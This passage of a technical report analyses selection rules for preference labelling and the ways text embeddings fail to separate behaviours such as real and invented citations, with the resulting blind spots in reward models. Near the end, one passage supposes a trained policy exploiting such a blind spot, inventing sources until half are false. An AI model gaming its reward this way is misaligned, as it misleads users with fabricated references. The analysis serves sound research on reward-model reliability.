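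BALD scores each query on its own, so a batch can fill up with near-duplicates. In Melo and colleagues' experiments, only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct. Their own rule, BAL-PM, adds a second term that favours prompts in thinly labelled parts of the embedding:

$$\text{score} = U + \lambda \left[ \log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\, \psi\big(n(x) + 1\big) \right]$$

Here $D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt's vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among all prompts, labelled and unlabelled, so it is large for an isolated prompt. The count $n(x)$ is the number of labelled prompts within that neighbourhood, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the whole term. The function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm, so the first few labelled neighbours lower the score most.

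The bracket comes from an estimate of the entropy of the labelled prompts, meaning how widely they spread over the embedding. The distances include the unlabelled pool because an estimate from the labelled prompts alone would be unreliable at first, when there are few of them. Those distances never change, so Melo and colleagues compute them once. After each choice they update the counts, which makes prompts near the chosen one less likely to be selected for the rest of the batch. The disagreement scores stay fixed until the next retraining.

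The second term gives isolated prompts higher scores regardless of their content. Melo and colleagues warn that nonsensical prompts could score highly if the language model scatters them across the embedding instead of grouping them together.

### Confidence bounds for each response

Melikidze and colleagues borrow from the theory of duelling bandits, which covers how to choose two options to compare when the only feedback is which one won. In their system, the options are 30 responses to a fixed prompt, which make 435 possible pairs. Because the rule picks one pair for every prompt, it affects which answers labellers compare but not which topics get labels.

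The embedding comes from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, whose weights stay frozen. Its last layer's vector at the final token goes into an ensemble of small networks. Their average output is the estimated reward $r$, and the standard deviation of their outputs, $\sigma$, measures the uncertainty. The confidence bounds on the reward are $r - c\sigma$ and $r + c\sigma$, where $c$ is a constant that the developer sets. From these come an optimistic and a pessimistic probability that response $j$ beats response $j'$:

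$$\overline{p} = \text{sigmoid}\big( (r_j + c\sigma_j) - (r_{j'} - c\sigma_{j'}) \big), \qquad \underline{p} = \text{sigmoid}\big( (r_j - c\sigma_j) - (r_{j'} + c\sigma_{j'}) \big)$$

InfoMax selects the pair with the widest gap between the two probabilities. DeltaUCB, one of the two rules that Melikidze and colleagues propose, selects the pair with the highest optimistic probability. Suppose response A has a reward of 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2, B has −1.0 with 0.3, and C has 0.5 with 1.0. With $c = 1$, the probabilities are:

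| Pair | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| A beats C | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| C beats B | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.39 |

InfoMax chooses C and B because the ensemble's reward estimates for C are so uncertain. DeltaUCB chooses A and B, the pair for which a large difference in quality is most plausible. A third rule, MaxMinLCB, first chooses the response with the best worst-case result, which is A, and then the opponent that produces that worst case, which is C. The other new rule, DRTS, draws a random reward for each response from between its bounds, then pairs the response with the highest draw with the one that has the lowest draw in a second set.

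DeltaUCB favours pairs with a large gap in quality, which Melikidze and colleagues argue give a cleaner training signal than pairs of two strong answers. D-optimal design gives less weight to pairs with a large gap, because the factor $p(1-p)$ in the Fisher information is small when one answer is very likely to be preferred. The methods differ partly because D-optimal design is meant to estimate the weights of a reward function precisely, whereas Melikidze and colleagues want a dataset that also works for training language models directly.

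The bounds can also count differences that don't affect preferences as uncertainty. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, adding a constant to every reward leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so two networks could make the same prediction for every comparison and still give quite different rewards. Melikidze and colleagues reduce this problem with a training penalty that keeps rewards centred near zero, but the bounds still treat the uncertainty of each response separately. If two responses have identical vectors, every network gives them equal rewards and BALD scores the pair at zero, yet the optimistic and pessimistic probabilities used by InfoMax can still be far apart.

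### Predictions alone and gradients

Two simple rules use only the current reward model's predictions. Entropy sampling picks the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50%, and maximum difference picks those with the largest predicted gap $|r_1 - r_2|$. They rank the same pool of queries in opposite orders. Neither rule measures distance in the embedding, so two queries with the same predicted gap get the same score however far apart they are. The embedding still matters if the reward model takes it as input, because it limits what the predictions can depend on.

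Entropy sampling is a standard method of active learning, and Shen and colleagues cite a 2009 survey for it. They take maximum difference from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), which also has an entropy rule, but a different one. That rule measures the language model's uncertainty about what to write, by sampling $N$ responses $y_n$ to a prompt $x$ and averaging their negative log-probabilities:

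$$\mathcal{H} \approx -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x)$$

That score applies to a prompt, whereas the version Shen and colleagues tested scores a pair of responses. A language model may spread its probability widely over possible wordings of an answer about magnesium and still predict with high probability which of two finished answers people will prefer.

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reward is implicit: it is high when training has made a response more likely than it was under the starting model. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, use this reward to build a different kind of selection embedding. For each response they compute the gradient of the implicit reward, a list of how much it would change if each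 of the language model's weights changed slightly. They then select the pair with the largest value of

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}, \qquad g = \nabla r(x, y_1) - \nabla r(x, y_2)$$

where $V$ adds up $gg^\top$ for the queries already selected. This is close to the optimal-design score, with gradients in place of embeddings and without the factor $p(1-p)$. After each choice Lin and colleagues update $V$, so the next query in the batch has to differ from the last.

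A gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so Lin and colleagues compute it only for a small set of added weights and compress the result with a random projection to, for example, 8,192 numbers. They also scale every gradient to the same length, because longer texts tend to produce smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short answers. The gradient depends on every token of the response through the model's weights, so two responses with similar pooled vectors may still have different gradients. The theory behind the score assumes a very wide, fully connected network, although Lin and colleagues argue that it extends to the transformers used for language models.

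The last column of this table describes the experiments above, and a developer could combine most of these rules with a different final reward model.

| Rule | What the score uses | Prompts or pairs | Does the final reward model share the embedding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | Difference between last-layer features, and predicted probability | Pairs | Yes |
| Design matrix | Difference between last-layer features | Pairs | Yes |
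| K-centre | Distance to the nearest labelled example | Either, depending on what the developer embeds | Yes, in the original image classifier |
| TypiClust | Distances to nearest neighbours, and cluster sizes | Either, depending on what the developer embeds | Not necessarily, since a separate task produces the features |
| BALD | Disagreement between predictions | Pairs | Yes |
| BAL-PM | Disagreement between predictions, and distances between prompt vectors | Both | Yes, one frozen language model supplies all the vectors |
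| InfoMax, DeltaUCB | Mean and spread of the predicted rewards | Pairs within each prompt | No, the final model starts from a different language model |
| Entropy, maximum difference | Predicted probability or reward gap | Pairs | Yes, but only the predictions affect the score |
| ActiveDPO | Difference between gradients of the implicit reward | Pairs | No separate reward model; the gradients come from the language model under training |

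## When an embedding fails to separate two behaviours

An embedding can omit the difference between a real and an invented magnesium trial, or make it too small to stand out from other differences. It can also encode the difference in a form that a simple reward model cannot use. Sometimes the developer has embedded the wrong piece of text.

### Four ways to lose a distinction

In an exact collision, two texts get the same vector. This can happen when an embedding model processes only the beginning of a text. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, studied a filter meant to detect false answers by comparing embeddings. Its default embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, drops everything after 256 tokens. Each test input was a passage followed by a question and an answer, and in every input above 1,000 tokens the cut-off removed the whole question and answer.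 A true and a false answer about the same long passage would therefore get identical vectors.

Without truncation, two different texts are very unlikely to collide, meaning to get exactly the same embedding. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the standard kind of text-generating model almost surely gives different texts different last-token vectors. The squared distance between two texts' vectors is an analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that random initialization has zero probability of choosing. For any two different texts, some choice of weights separates them, which rules out the first case, and gradient descent cannot move the weights into the zero-probability set. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons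 on six language models.

The theorem has exceptions, such as when the numbers in the vector are rounded to save space. More importantly, it sets no minimum distance between vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues counted a collision only if two vectors were within 0.000001 of each other, but vectors can be much farther apart than that and still be too close for the difference to matter.

In a near collision, the vectors for two behaviours differ, but by far less than answers ordinarily differ in topic or style. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found a dangerous example in a deployed system, where an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness and an instruction to administer it had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

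The vector can also contain a distinction that a linear head cannot use, since the head computes the reward as a weighted sum of the vector's numbers. Suppose one number, $a$, is +1 if the cited author works on sleep and −1 if the author works on the heart. Another number, $b$, does the same for the journal, and a citation is real when the two match and invented when they don't. A linear head gives the reward $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$. The rewards for the two real combinations add up to $2c$, and so do the rewards for the two invented ones, so no weights can put both real citations above both invented ones. A network with a hidden layer can separate them by computing the product $ab$.

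Finally, the embedding may leave out text needed to tell the two behaviours apart. A prompt embedding, like the one in Melo and colleagues' rule, cannot show how two responses differ because it never includes them. Embedding a response without its prompt causes a similar problem, because "Yes, that dose is safe" may be right after one question and wrong after another. A better embedding model would not help in either case, so the developer has to include the missing text.

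### Why embeddings lose distinctions

The benchmarks used to compare embedding models emphasise topic as heavily as the training pairs do. Cao (2025) points out in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that a standard scale for rating sentence similarity mainly measures topic and leaves out negation.

Blair and colleagues describe the consequence with a simple formula. Let $a$ be an opinion that a person has written, $p$ a statement the person agrees with, and $n$ one they reject. If $s$ is cosine similarity, then

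$$s(a,p) - s(a,n) = \Delta_{\text{stance}} + \Delta_{\text{wording}}$$

Cosine similarity gives equal weight to the directions in the embedding that carry people's stance and to everything else, including wording and style. If people who agree also tend to use similar words, the similarity in wording helps, and the embedding seems to capture agreement better than it does. To separate the two effects, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o write 875 sets of statements in which the agreeing statement used new words and the disagreeing one kept the original wording. The embedding model BGE-large put the agreeing statement closer than the disagreeing one in 59.2% of natural examples but only 6.3% of the GPT-4o sets. Sentence-T5-XL's rate fell from 65.2% to 48.3%.

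Pooling then makes small differences smaller. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, treat the vector of a text as the average of its sentences' vectors. If there are $k$ sentence vectors of length 1, with an average cosine distance of $C_{\text{pair}}$ between them, their average distance from the pooled vector is

$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\, C_{\text{pair}}}$$

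The more varied the sentences are, the less the pooled vector resembles any of them. For 20 sentences with $C_{\text{pair}} = 0.5$, the average cosine distance between a sentence and the pooled vector is 0.28. If one of the 20 contains the invented citation, and its cosine distance from the honest version is 0.1, swapping one for the other moves the pooled vector by about 3% of its length. The cosine distance between the two whole answers is therefore at most about 0.0005.

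Real embedding models do not simply average separate sentences, but the relationship still held fairly well when Gao and colleagues tested it with BGE-large on scientific papers. The rank correlation between the variety of ten sentences and their distance from the joint embedding was 0.88. Using the last token's vector instead of an average does not avoid the problem. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), last-token vectors did consistently worse than averages on CounterFact, a test set in which shared words are misleading.

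Limited dimension is another possible cause. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider $n$ texts with vectors of length 1 and $d$ dimensions. A query vector picks out a set of $k$ texts if it scores each of them at least $2\gamma$ higher than every other text. If every possible set of $k$ has a query that picks it out, then

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

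The proof is a packing argument. The queries for two different sets must be at least $2\gamma$ apart, so balls of radius $\gamma$ around them don't overlap. All the balls fit inside a larger one of radius $1 + \gamma$, so its volume limits how many there can be. With $\gamma = 0.1$, picking out every pair from 1,000 texts takes at least 6 dimensions, and picking out every set of 1,000 from a million takes at least 3,296.

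So no embedding of fixed size can keep every possible grouping of a large collection clearly apart. But Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not identify which groupings fail, and a reward model needs far fewer than all of them. Separating real from invented citations could take a single dimension. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that this or any other particular distinction is missing.

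Their experiments suggest that training can limit an embedding more than its number of dimensions does. They wrote 46 short profiles of people and 1,000 queries asking who likes a certain thing, with two correct profiles for each query. Vectors optimised directly for the task needed only 12 dimensions. Yet the best of the embedding models tested, which had 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, retrieved less than 60% of the correct profiles in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the profiles as text, answered all 1,000 queries correctly.

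Feature collapse happens when training gives the same or nearly the same features to inputs that the model should distinguish. It can happen in a reward model that trains a small network on top of a frozen embedding. If none of the labels so far depend on invented citations, the network's hidden layers can discard information about them without increasing the training loss. A common type of hidden unit outputs zero for every negative input, so two responses that give it inputs of −0.3 and −0.8 become identical at that unit.

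Feature collapse is different from a general crowding of the vectors, which preserves relative differences if all distances shrink together. Gao and colleagues found that the average cosine distance between sentences was about 0.2 in e5-large, 0.6 in BGE-large and 0.8 in all-mpnet, although the three perform about equally well in practice.

### What text embeddings miss

Negation is the best-studied failure. Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, wrote a negated copy of the first sentence in each pair, and used ten embedding models to test whether the first sentence was closer to its negated copy or to the second sentence. The negated copy was closer in 52% of cases when people had rated the pair 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1, and still in about 23% when they had rated it above 0.8.

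Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested 29 embedding models on sentences altered to change their meaning but keep most of their wording. They checked whether each altered sentence was at least as similar to the original as a true paraphrase was. This happened in 31% of cases when they replaced a word with its opposite, 29% when they added a negation, and 21% when they swapped roles, as in "The tiger bites the snake" for "The snake bites the tiger". The best model, sentence-t5-large, scored 0.95 when the paraphrases kept most of the original words but 0.80 when they were freer.

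Some of this failure comes from how researchers build the tests. They usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, but paraphrase it by changing most of the words. In Frias's examples, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original and full rewrites about 6%, which made every embedding look worse than chance. Frias then balanced the word overlap and measured how often a pair that agreed had more similar embeddings than a pair that did not (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance). Scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 across nine setups. The two strongest models scored 0.79 to 0.90 at telling complete reversals from paraphrases with equally high overlap. The test had only 80 pairs, so these figures are rough.

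Blair and colleagues deliberately built the same imbalance into their triplets. A score of 6.3% on them shows how heavily wording outweighs stance in cosine similarity, but the vector may still contain the stance, as sentence-T5-XL's vectors largely did. Blair and colleagues kept that model frozen and used people's votes to fit a linear map for each topic. Using distances in the mapped space, they classified 81% of the hard triplets correctly, against 48% with plain cosine. A simpler score, which for any one person is a weighted sum of the numbers in the statement's embedding, reached 73%.

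*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found something similar in the text encoder of a model that handles images and text. Adding "not" shifted the vector by 31% of its length in a fairly consistent direction, but the model's similarity scores did not use the shift.

Embeddings also handle changed numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. One might ask who owns over 15% of a company, with answers giving stakes of 20% and 5%. Across 13 embedding models and 18 number formats, the correct answer was closer to the question only 54% of the time. NV-Embed-v2 reached 74% on decimals like 0.8 but 52% on ordinary whole numbers. Most models did better when the researchers removed the context around the numbers.

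Here too the vectors hold more than cosine similarity reveals. Deng and colleagues trained a linear regression to recover the number from the answer's vector, and report adjusted R² values above 1. That can only happen when a vector has more dimensions than the test set has answers, and it makes their ranking of the models misleading. Reversing the adjustment, assuming 300 test answers, gives an ordinary R² of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. (Some of that may come from context, because share prices and percentages have different typical sizes.)

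False statements in otherwise plausible answers are closest to the magnesium example. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) measured the similarity between answers and their source documents, and set a threshold meant to catch 95% of the false answers that ChatGPT had written for the HaluEval benchmark. With both BGE-base and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, that threshold also flagged every correct answer. GPT-4o-mini, which read the text, caught 67% of the false answers and flagged only 7% of the correct ones. To catch the same 67%, the embedding method would have flagged about 78% of the correct answers. False answers that Sinha made by swapping in the answer to another question were easy to detect, presumably because they differed in content as well as accuracy.

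A longer reading window did not solve this. Ronchetti replaced the truncating model with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which can read over 30,000 tokens, but detection of false answers stayed near chance at every length, with AUROC between 0.46 and 0.56. The internal vectors of ordinary language models prompted to classify the input reached 0.85 on inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, but only 0.61 on longer ones. Both studies used similarity scores and did not train a linear probe, so the vectors may contain more information than these results show.

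Newer embedding models have improved unevenly. In Deng and colleagues' tests, models built on large language models averaged 56%, while older encoders averaged 51%. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tested more than 25 models on logical relations, such as whether one category includes another. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B did best with 74%, while older models such as MiniLM and MPNet mostly scored 63 to 66%. However, text-embedding-3-large scored 39% and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B only 22%. Size did not help within the Qwen3 family either, as the 8-billion-parameter version also scored 74%.

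### The minimal-pair test

General benchmarks cannot settle whether a particular embedding separates a particular behaviour. A minimal-pair test can. The developer writes pairs of texts, $x_i$ and $x_i'$, that differ only in the behaviour, and first calculates

$$\rho = \frac{\text{average distance between } x_i \text{ and } x_i'}{\text{average distance between unrelated texts}}$$

The division is necessary because the typical distance varies between embeddings. A cosine distance of 0.04 is 20% of the typical distance in e5-large but only 5% in all-mpnet, according to Gao and colleagues' figures. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) used a similar ratio to test models that embed both text and audio. In one of them, WAVE-7B, negating a sound in a description moved the vector only 0.12 times as far as replacing it with a different sound.

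The test also needs a control, because any edit moves the vector a little. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares inserting "not" with inserting the same number of harmless tokens at the same places in a sentence. For citations, the control could be swapping one real paper for another.

The second part is a linear probe. The developer trains a logistic regression on the difference between the two vectors in each pair, to predict which text shows the behaviour, and tests it on new pairs. Training the probe is the same calculation as fitting a linear reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, so the probe's accuracy estimates what such a reward model could learn from the same number of correct labels. Testing on new pairs is essential because, with 4,096 dimensions, a probe can usually fit 300 training pairs perfectly even if their labels are random.

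Suppose a developer writes 500 pairs of answers, one with a real citation and one with an invented citation, and gets these distances:

| Comparison | Average cosine distance | Share of typical distance |
|---|---|---|
| Real and invented citation | 0.004 | 0.8% |
| Two different real citations | 0.004 | 0.8% |
| Unrelated answers | 0.5 | 100% |

This is a near collision. The control moves the vector just as far, so the distance probably reflects the changed names and titles rather than the fact that one paper doesn't exist.

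The developer then trains a probe on 300 of the pairs, and it ranks 124 of the other 200 (62%) correctly. Random guessing would score that high less than once in a thousand tries, so the embedding contains some information about the difference, perhaps because the language model has memorised well-known papers. But a linear reward model trained on the same pairs would misrank about 38% of new ones. If a probe with a hidden layer reached 85%, the linear head would be the main problem. If that probe also scored about 62%, the developer would need more pairs or a different embedding.

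Even when an embedding captures a distinction, a small distance also makes it harder to use. For vectors of length 1, a cosine distance of 0.004 is a straight-line distance of about 0.09, compared with 1.0 for unrelated answers. To predict a 90% preference for the real citation, a linear head needs a reward difference of 2.2, so it needs a weight of at least 25 in that direction. Two unrelated answers that happened to differ by 0.09 in the same direction would then also get an unjustified reward difference of 2.2.

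### When merging two texts is right

Sometimes an embedding should merge two texts. If one answer recommends taking magnesium "an hour before bed" and another "60 minutes before bed", the difference doesn't matter. Giving both the same vector means that a label on one also applies to the other. Blair and colleagues explicitly aim for distances that depend only on stance and values, not on wording or style. Their linear maps kept 20 dimensions, and accuracy on natural examples rose from 65% to 78%, although learning from votes on each topic also contributed.

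When an embedding merges two behaviours, a minimal-pair test finds a tiny distance between them and a probe at chance, whether or not the merger is harmful. Only people's judgements can show whether it is, and those depend on the context. Stakes of 20% and 21% in a company are interchangeable if the question is who owns over 15%, but not if it is who owns over 20%. An even split between judges does not show that a merger is harmless, because half of them may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. An embedding that merges those answers would prevent any later model from learning who prefers which.

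Labellers who haven't looked up the magnesium trials can also seem indifferent between the two answers, which would make merging them look correct. The developer should ask people who have checked the references, and ask them in settings where the difference could matter.

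## Whether selection neglects what the embedding cannot separate

The weaknesses of embeddings suggest a simple explanation for some blind spots. If the selection embedding gives real and invented citations nearly the same vector, the selection rule will pass over the invented ones, labellers won't see them, and the reward model won't learn to score them lower. This argument depends on four claims:

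1. The rule collects fewer labels on the behaviour than random selection would.
2. It avoids queries that compare the two behaviours directly.
3. If the embedding does separate them slightly, the rule ignores the difference.
4. The reward model would have learned the distinction from the missing labels.

Each claim is true of some systems and false of others. The calculations that test them here are original to this report and apply the published formulas to simple cases.

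### A rare behaviour in a crowded cluster

Suppose the embedding puts all answers about supplements into one cluster, and 5% of those answers invent a citation. If the vectors don't indicate which ones, the selection rule cannot favour or avoid those answers within the cluster. It can affect how many of them are labelled only by changing how many labels the whole cluster gets.

Let the cluster hold a share $m$ of the pool and receive a share $s$ of the $N$ labels, and let $q$ be the share of its answers that show the behaviour. The expected number of labels on the behaviour is $Nsq$, against $Nmq$ under random selection, so the ratio is

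$$\frac{Nsq}{Nmq} = \frac{s}{m}$$

Because the rarity of the behaviour cancels out, inseparability causes neglect only when $s < m$, that is, when the rule gives a crowded cluster fewer labels than is proportional to its size.

The effect can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 labels to assign, and one cluster holds 40% of the pool, with invented citations in 5% of its queries. Random selection gives the cluster about 400 labels, of which about 20 fall on invented citations. A rule that spreads labels evenly over 100 clusters gives it only 10, so the expected number on invented citations is 0.5. The chance that none fall on invented citations is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, compared with about two in a billion under random selection.

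The same rule has the opposite effect on a sparse cluster. Suppose a cluster of unusual answers makes up 0.2% of the pool, and half of them invent a citation. Random selection gives the answers with invented citations about one label. The even-spreading rule again gives the cluster 10 labels, so about five go to those answers. The embedding still cannot tell real citations from invented ones, but answers with invented citations get five times as many labels as they would under random selection.

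K-centre selection, which always picks the example farthest from anything labelled, undersamples dense clusters the most. If every answer in a cluster has the same vector, labelling one reduces the distance to zero for all of them, and K-centre won't pick from that cluster again while any other example is still some distance away. An invented citation gets a label only if that single pick contains one, which has a 5% chance. TypiClust is less extreme because it uses as many clusters as there are labels, so it may split a large group into many clusters and label an example from each.

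The rule of Melo and colleagues also favours sparse regions, through the term $\log D(x)$, where $D(x)$ measures the distance from a prompt to its neighbours. Halving this distance lowers the term by 0.69, which is also the highest disagreement score a pair can get when the entropies use natural logarithms. With a weight of $\lambda = 1$, this drop can therefore cancel out the strongest possible disagreement. The term uses only prompts, so it reduces selection from popular topics, whatever kinds of answer they contain.

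Selection rules that use the reward model's predictions can neglect a cluster of queries even if they ignore its density. Suppose many queries compare an answer that names a source with one that doesn't. Labellers look up the source and prefer the sourced answer unless the source is invented, which happens 5% of the time. If the embedding records that there is a source but not whether it exists, a well-fitted reward model predicts a 95% preference for the sourced answer in every pair. The factor $p(1-p)$ in D-optimal selection is then 0.0475, compared with 0.25 when either answer is equally likely to be preferred. Each of these queries, including those with invented sources, therefore counts for 19% as much as an evenly split one.

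By contrast, the rules Melikidze and colleagues tested select exactly one pair from every prompt, so $s$ equals $m$ for any cluster of prompts. These rules can neglect a behaviour only through which two responses they select for each prompt.

### Comparing the two behaviours directly

Suppose a query's two responses, one with a real citation and one with an invented citation, have identical embedding vectors. Their difference vector $z$ is then zero, and any reward model that uses this embedding gives them the same reward. The selection rules differ greatly from one another in how they treat such a query.

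| Rule | Score for two responses with identical vectors | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | Multiplies the determinant by 1, so there is no gain | Lowest |
| Design matrix | Adds a matrix of zeros | Lowest |
| Maximum difference | The predicted gap is 0 | Lowest |
| BALD | Every network predicts 50%, so disagreement is 0 | Lowest |
| Entropy | 1 bit, the maximum | Highest |
| InfoMax | Grows with the uncertainty about each response | Often high |
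| DeltaUCB | Grows with the uncertainty about each response | Below pairs with the same uncertainties and a predicted gap |

The second claim therefore holds for the first four rules and is the reverse of the truth for entropy sampling.

InfoMax can favour the pair because it adds the two responses' uncertainties as if their rewards could vary independently, with one at the top of its range while the other is at the bottom. Suppose the ensemble's uncertainty about each response's reward is 1.0 and the constant $c$ is 1. The optimistic probability that the first response wins is sigmoid(2) = 0.88, the pessimistic one is 0.12, and the gap is 0.76. But each network gives both responses exactly the same reward, so the networks do not disagree about this comparison. Among pairs with the same two uncertainties, the gap is widest when the predicted rewards are equal, as they are here. A predicted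 difference of 2 would reduce it to 0.48.

DeltaUCB ranks pairs using only the optimistic probability. It gives the identical pair 0.88, lower than the 0.95 it gives a pair with the same uncertainties and a predicted reward gap of 1. The identical pair can still rank first if the ensemble's uncertainty about it is unusually high. For $c = 1$, this happens when every other response has a lower uncertainty than the identical two, and the difference in uncertainty is larger than the difference in predicted reward. For example, if the identical responses each have an uncertainty of 1.0 and another response has 0.4, its predicted reward must differ from theirs by less than 0.6. With 28 other responses to the same prompt, at least one is likely to fail this condition.

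Whether it is good to select a pair that the embedding cannot separate depends on the final reward model. If that model takes the same frozen embedding as input, the label has no effect, because the training gradient for a comparison is proportional to the difference between the gradients of the two rewards, which is zero for identical inputs. The prediction stays at 50%, so entropy sampling will rank similar pairs first again in the next round. If a pool of 20,000 queries contains 125 such pairs, they can fill a batch of 125 labels without changing the reward model. If the final reward model takes the text itself as input, those 125 labels may be the most useful ones in the dataset.

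A reward model that takes the text as input can also learn to distinguish real citations from invented ones without any direct comparison between them. Some queries can show that answers with real citations beat unsourced answers, and others that unsourced answers beat answers with invented citations. The selection rule cannot distinguish these two kinds of query, so nothing in the rule steers selection away from either.

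Indirect comparisons require more labels. Suppose an answer without a source has a reward of 0, one with a real source 1 and one with an invented source −1. Comparing the real and invented sources directly gives $p = 0.88$ and 0.105 units of Fisher information about the difference between their rewards. Comparing either one with the answer without a source gives $p = 0.73$ or $0.27$ and 0.197 units, but only about that one reward. With $n$ labels, the variance of the estimated difference is about $9.5/n$ from direct comparisons and $20.3/n$ from indirect ones split equally between the two kinds. Indirect comparisons therefore need about twice as many labels for the same precision, and up to four times as many when the true difference is very small.

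### Small differences

Exact collisions are rare, so in practice $z$ is usually small but nonzero. D-optimal selection in its basic form does not overlook a difference merely because it is small, since its choices do not depend on the scale of a feature. It compares each new query with the information that past queries have supplied in the same direction, and if a feature is small, the past information about it is small too.

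Suppose 100 past queries had responses that differed by 1 in one feature, and another 100 had responses that differed by 0.05 in a second feature. For simplicity, use the design matrix, which leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$. The past information is $100 \times 1^2 = 100$ about the large feature and $100 \times 0.05^2 = 0.25$ about the small one. One more query of each kind multiplies the determinant by

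$$1 + \frac{1^2}{100} = 1.01 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 + \frac{0.05^2}{0.25} = 1.01$$

The gains are equal, and they would stay equal if the small feature were a million times smaller.

The basic form often cannot be used, though. A batch of 125 queries supplies information about at most 125 directions, so the determinant is zero for any embedding with more dimensions than that. Shen and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a Bayesian version that adds a constant to every diagonal entry of the matrix. This constant, called a ridge, expresses a prior belief that the weights are not very large. With a ridge of 1, the two gains become

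$$1 + \frac{1}{101} = 1.0099 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 + \frac{0.0025}{1.25} = 1.002$$

Another query about the large feature now adds five times as much.

The ridge matters even more for a distinction that nobody has labelled yet. Without it, an unexplored direction takes priority, because the determinant stays at zero until a query covers that direction. With a ridge of 1, the first query about the small feature raises the determinant by only 0.25%. A query about a large feature that already has $n$ labels raises it by $1/(n+1)$, which stays above 0.25% until $n$ reaches 399. With 50 large features, the rule would select almost 20,000 queries about them before its first query about the small one.

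A developer can reduce the problem by choosing a smaller ridge or by rescaling the features so that they all vary equally. But many of the low-variance directions in an embedding are probably noise, and rescaling makes the selection rule explore those too.

The fast approximation that Shen and colleagues use measures information over the whole unlabelled pool, so without a ridge, and with equal predicted probabilities, the score a pair gets from a feature depends only on how many pairs in the pool differ in it. If 100 pairs differ by the same amount, each scores 0.01. If only 10 do, each scores 0.1. A rare distinction therefore adds more to a pair's score than a common one, however small it is in the embedding, as long as the embedding captures it at all.

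Distance rules have no such protection. K-centre selection won't label both of two answers 0.05 apart until every answer is within that distance of a labelled one. In $d$ dimensions, shrinking the covering distance from 1 to 0.05 takes roughly $20^d$ times as many labels, or 8,000 times as many in three dimensions.

Disagreement between networks also shrinks when the two responses differ less in a feature. Suppose two networks were trained on no labels that depend on a certain feature, and their random starting weights on it are +1 and −1. If two responses differ by 1 in this feature, the networks give the response with more of it a 73% and a 27% chance of being preferred, and the BALD score is 0.16 bits. If the responses differ by 0.05, the predictions are 51.25% and 48.75%, and the score falls to about 0.0005 bits. The second pair scores about 350 times lower, even though the networks have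 learned nothing about the feature in either case.

### Whether the missing labels would help

If the reward model uses the same frozen embedding as the selection rule, and two behaviours have the same vector, the model must give them the same reward. Labels can change that reward but cannot make it differ between the two behaviours, so no selection rule can fix the error when one behaviour is better than the other.

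In the earlier example, answers with real sources deserve a reward of 1, those with invented sources −1, and those without a source 0. When 5% of sources are invented, a labeller prefers the sourced answer 71% of the time, and the reward model gives all sourced answers about 0.89. If training then exploits this until half the sources are invented, new labels on the policy's responses will split evenly and bring the shared reward down to 0. The model then stops rewarding real sources as well as invented ones. The blind spot is representation-caused, meaning that no added labels can close it.

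When two inputs nearly collide in the embedding, labels can help only as far as the embedding still separates them. A probe trained on minimal pairs estimates that limit.

The argument about neglect is strongest when the selection embedding lacks a distinction that the reward model could learn. This can happen in the system built by Melikidze and colleagues, whose final reward model learns from the text. If their rules miss invented citations, selection would cause a blind spot, and labelling the missing queries could remove it. In the opposite case, the selection embedding makes a distinction that the reward representation lacks, so the developer collects the right labels but the reward model cannot learn the distinction from them.

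Even a reward model that learns from text starts with tendencies from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* cites a 2025 observation by Christian and colleagues about two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Gemma gave its highest rewards to variations of "Love" and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom". Such inherited differences were surprisingly durable in the later paper's own training experiments, so a few labels may not be enough to override a tendency from pretraining.

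Some selection embeddings change as labels come in, such as the last hidden layer, which Shen and colleagues retrain after every round. If labellers have judged enough invented citations, retraining can move real and invented citations further apart, and the rule will then select more pairs that contrast them. If labellers have judged none, feature collapse can move the two closer together, making the rule even less likely to select those pairs.

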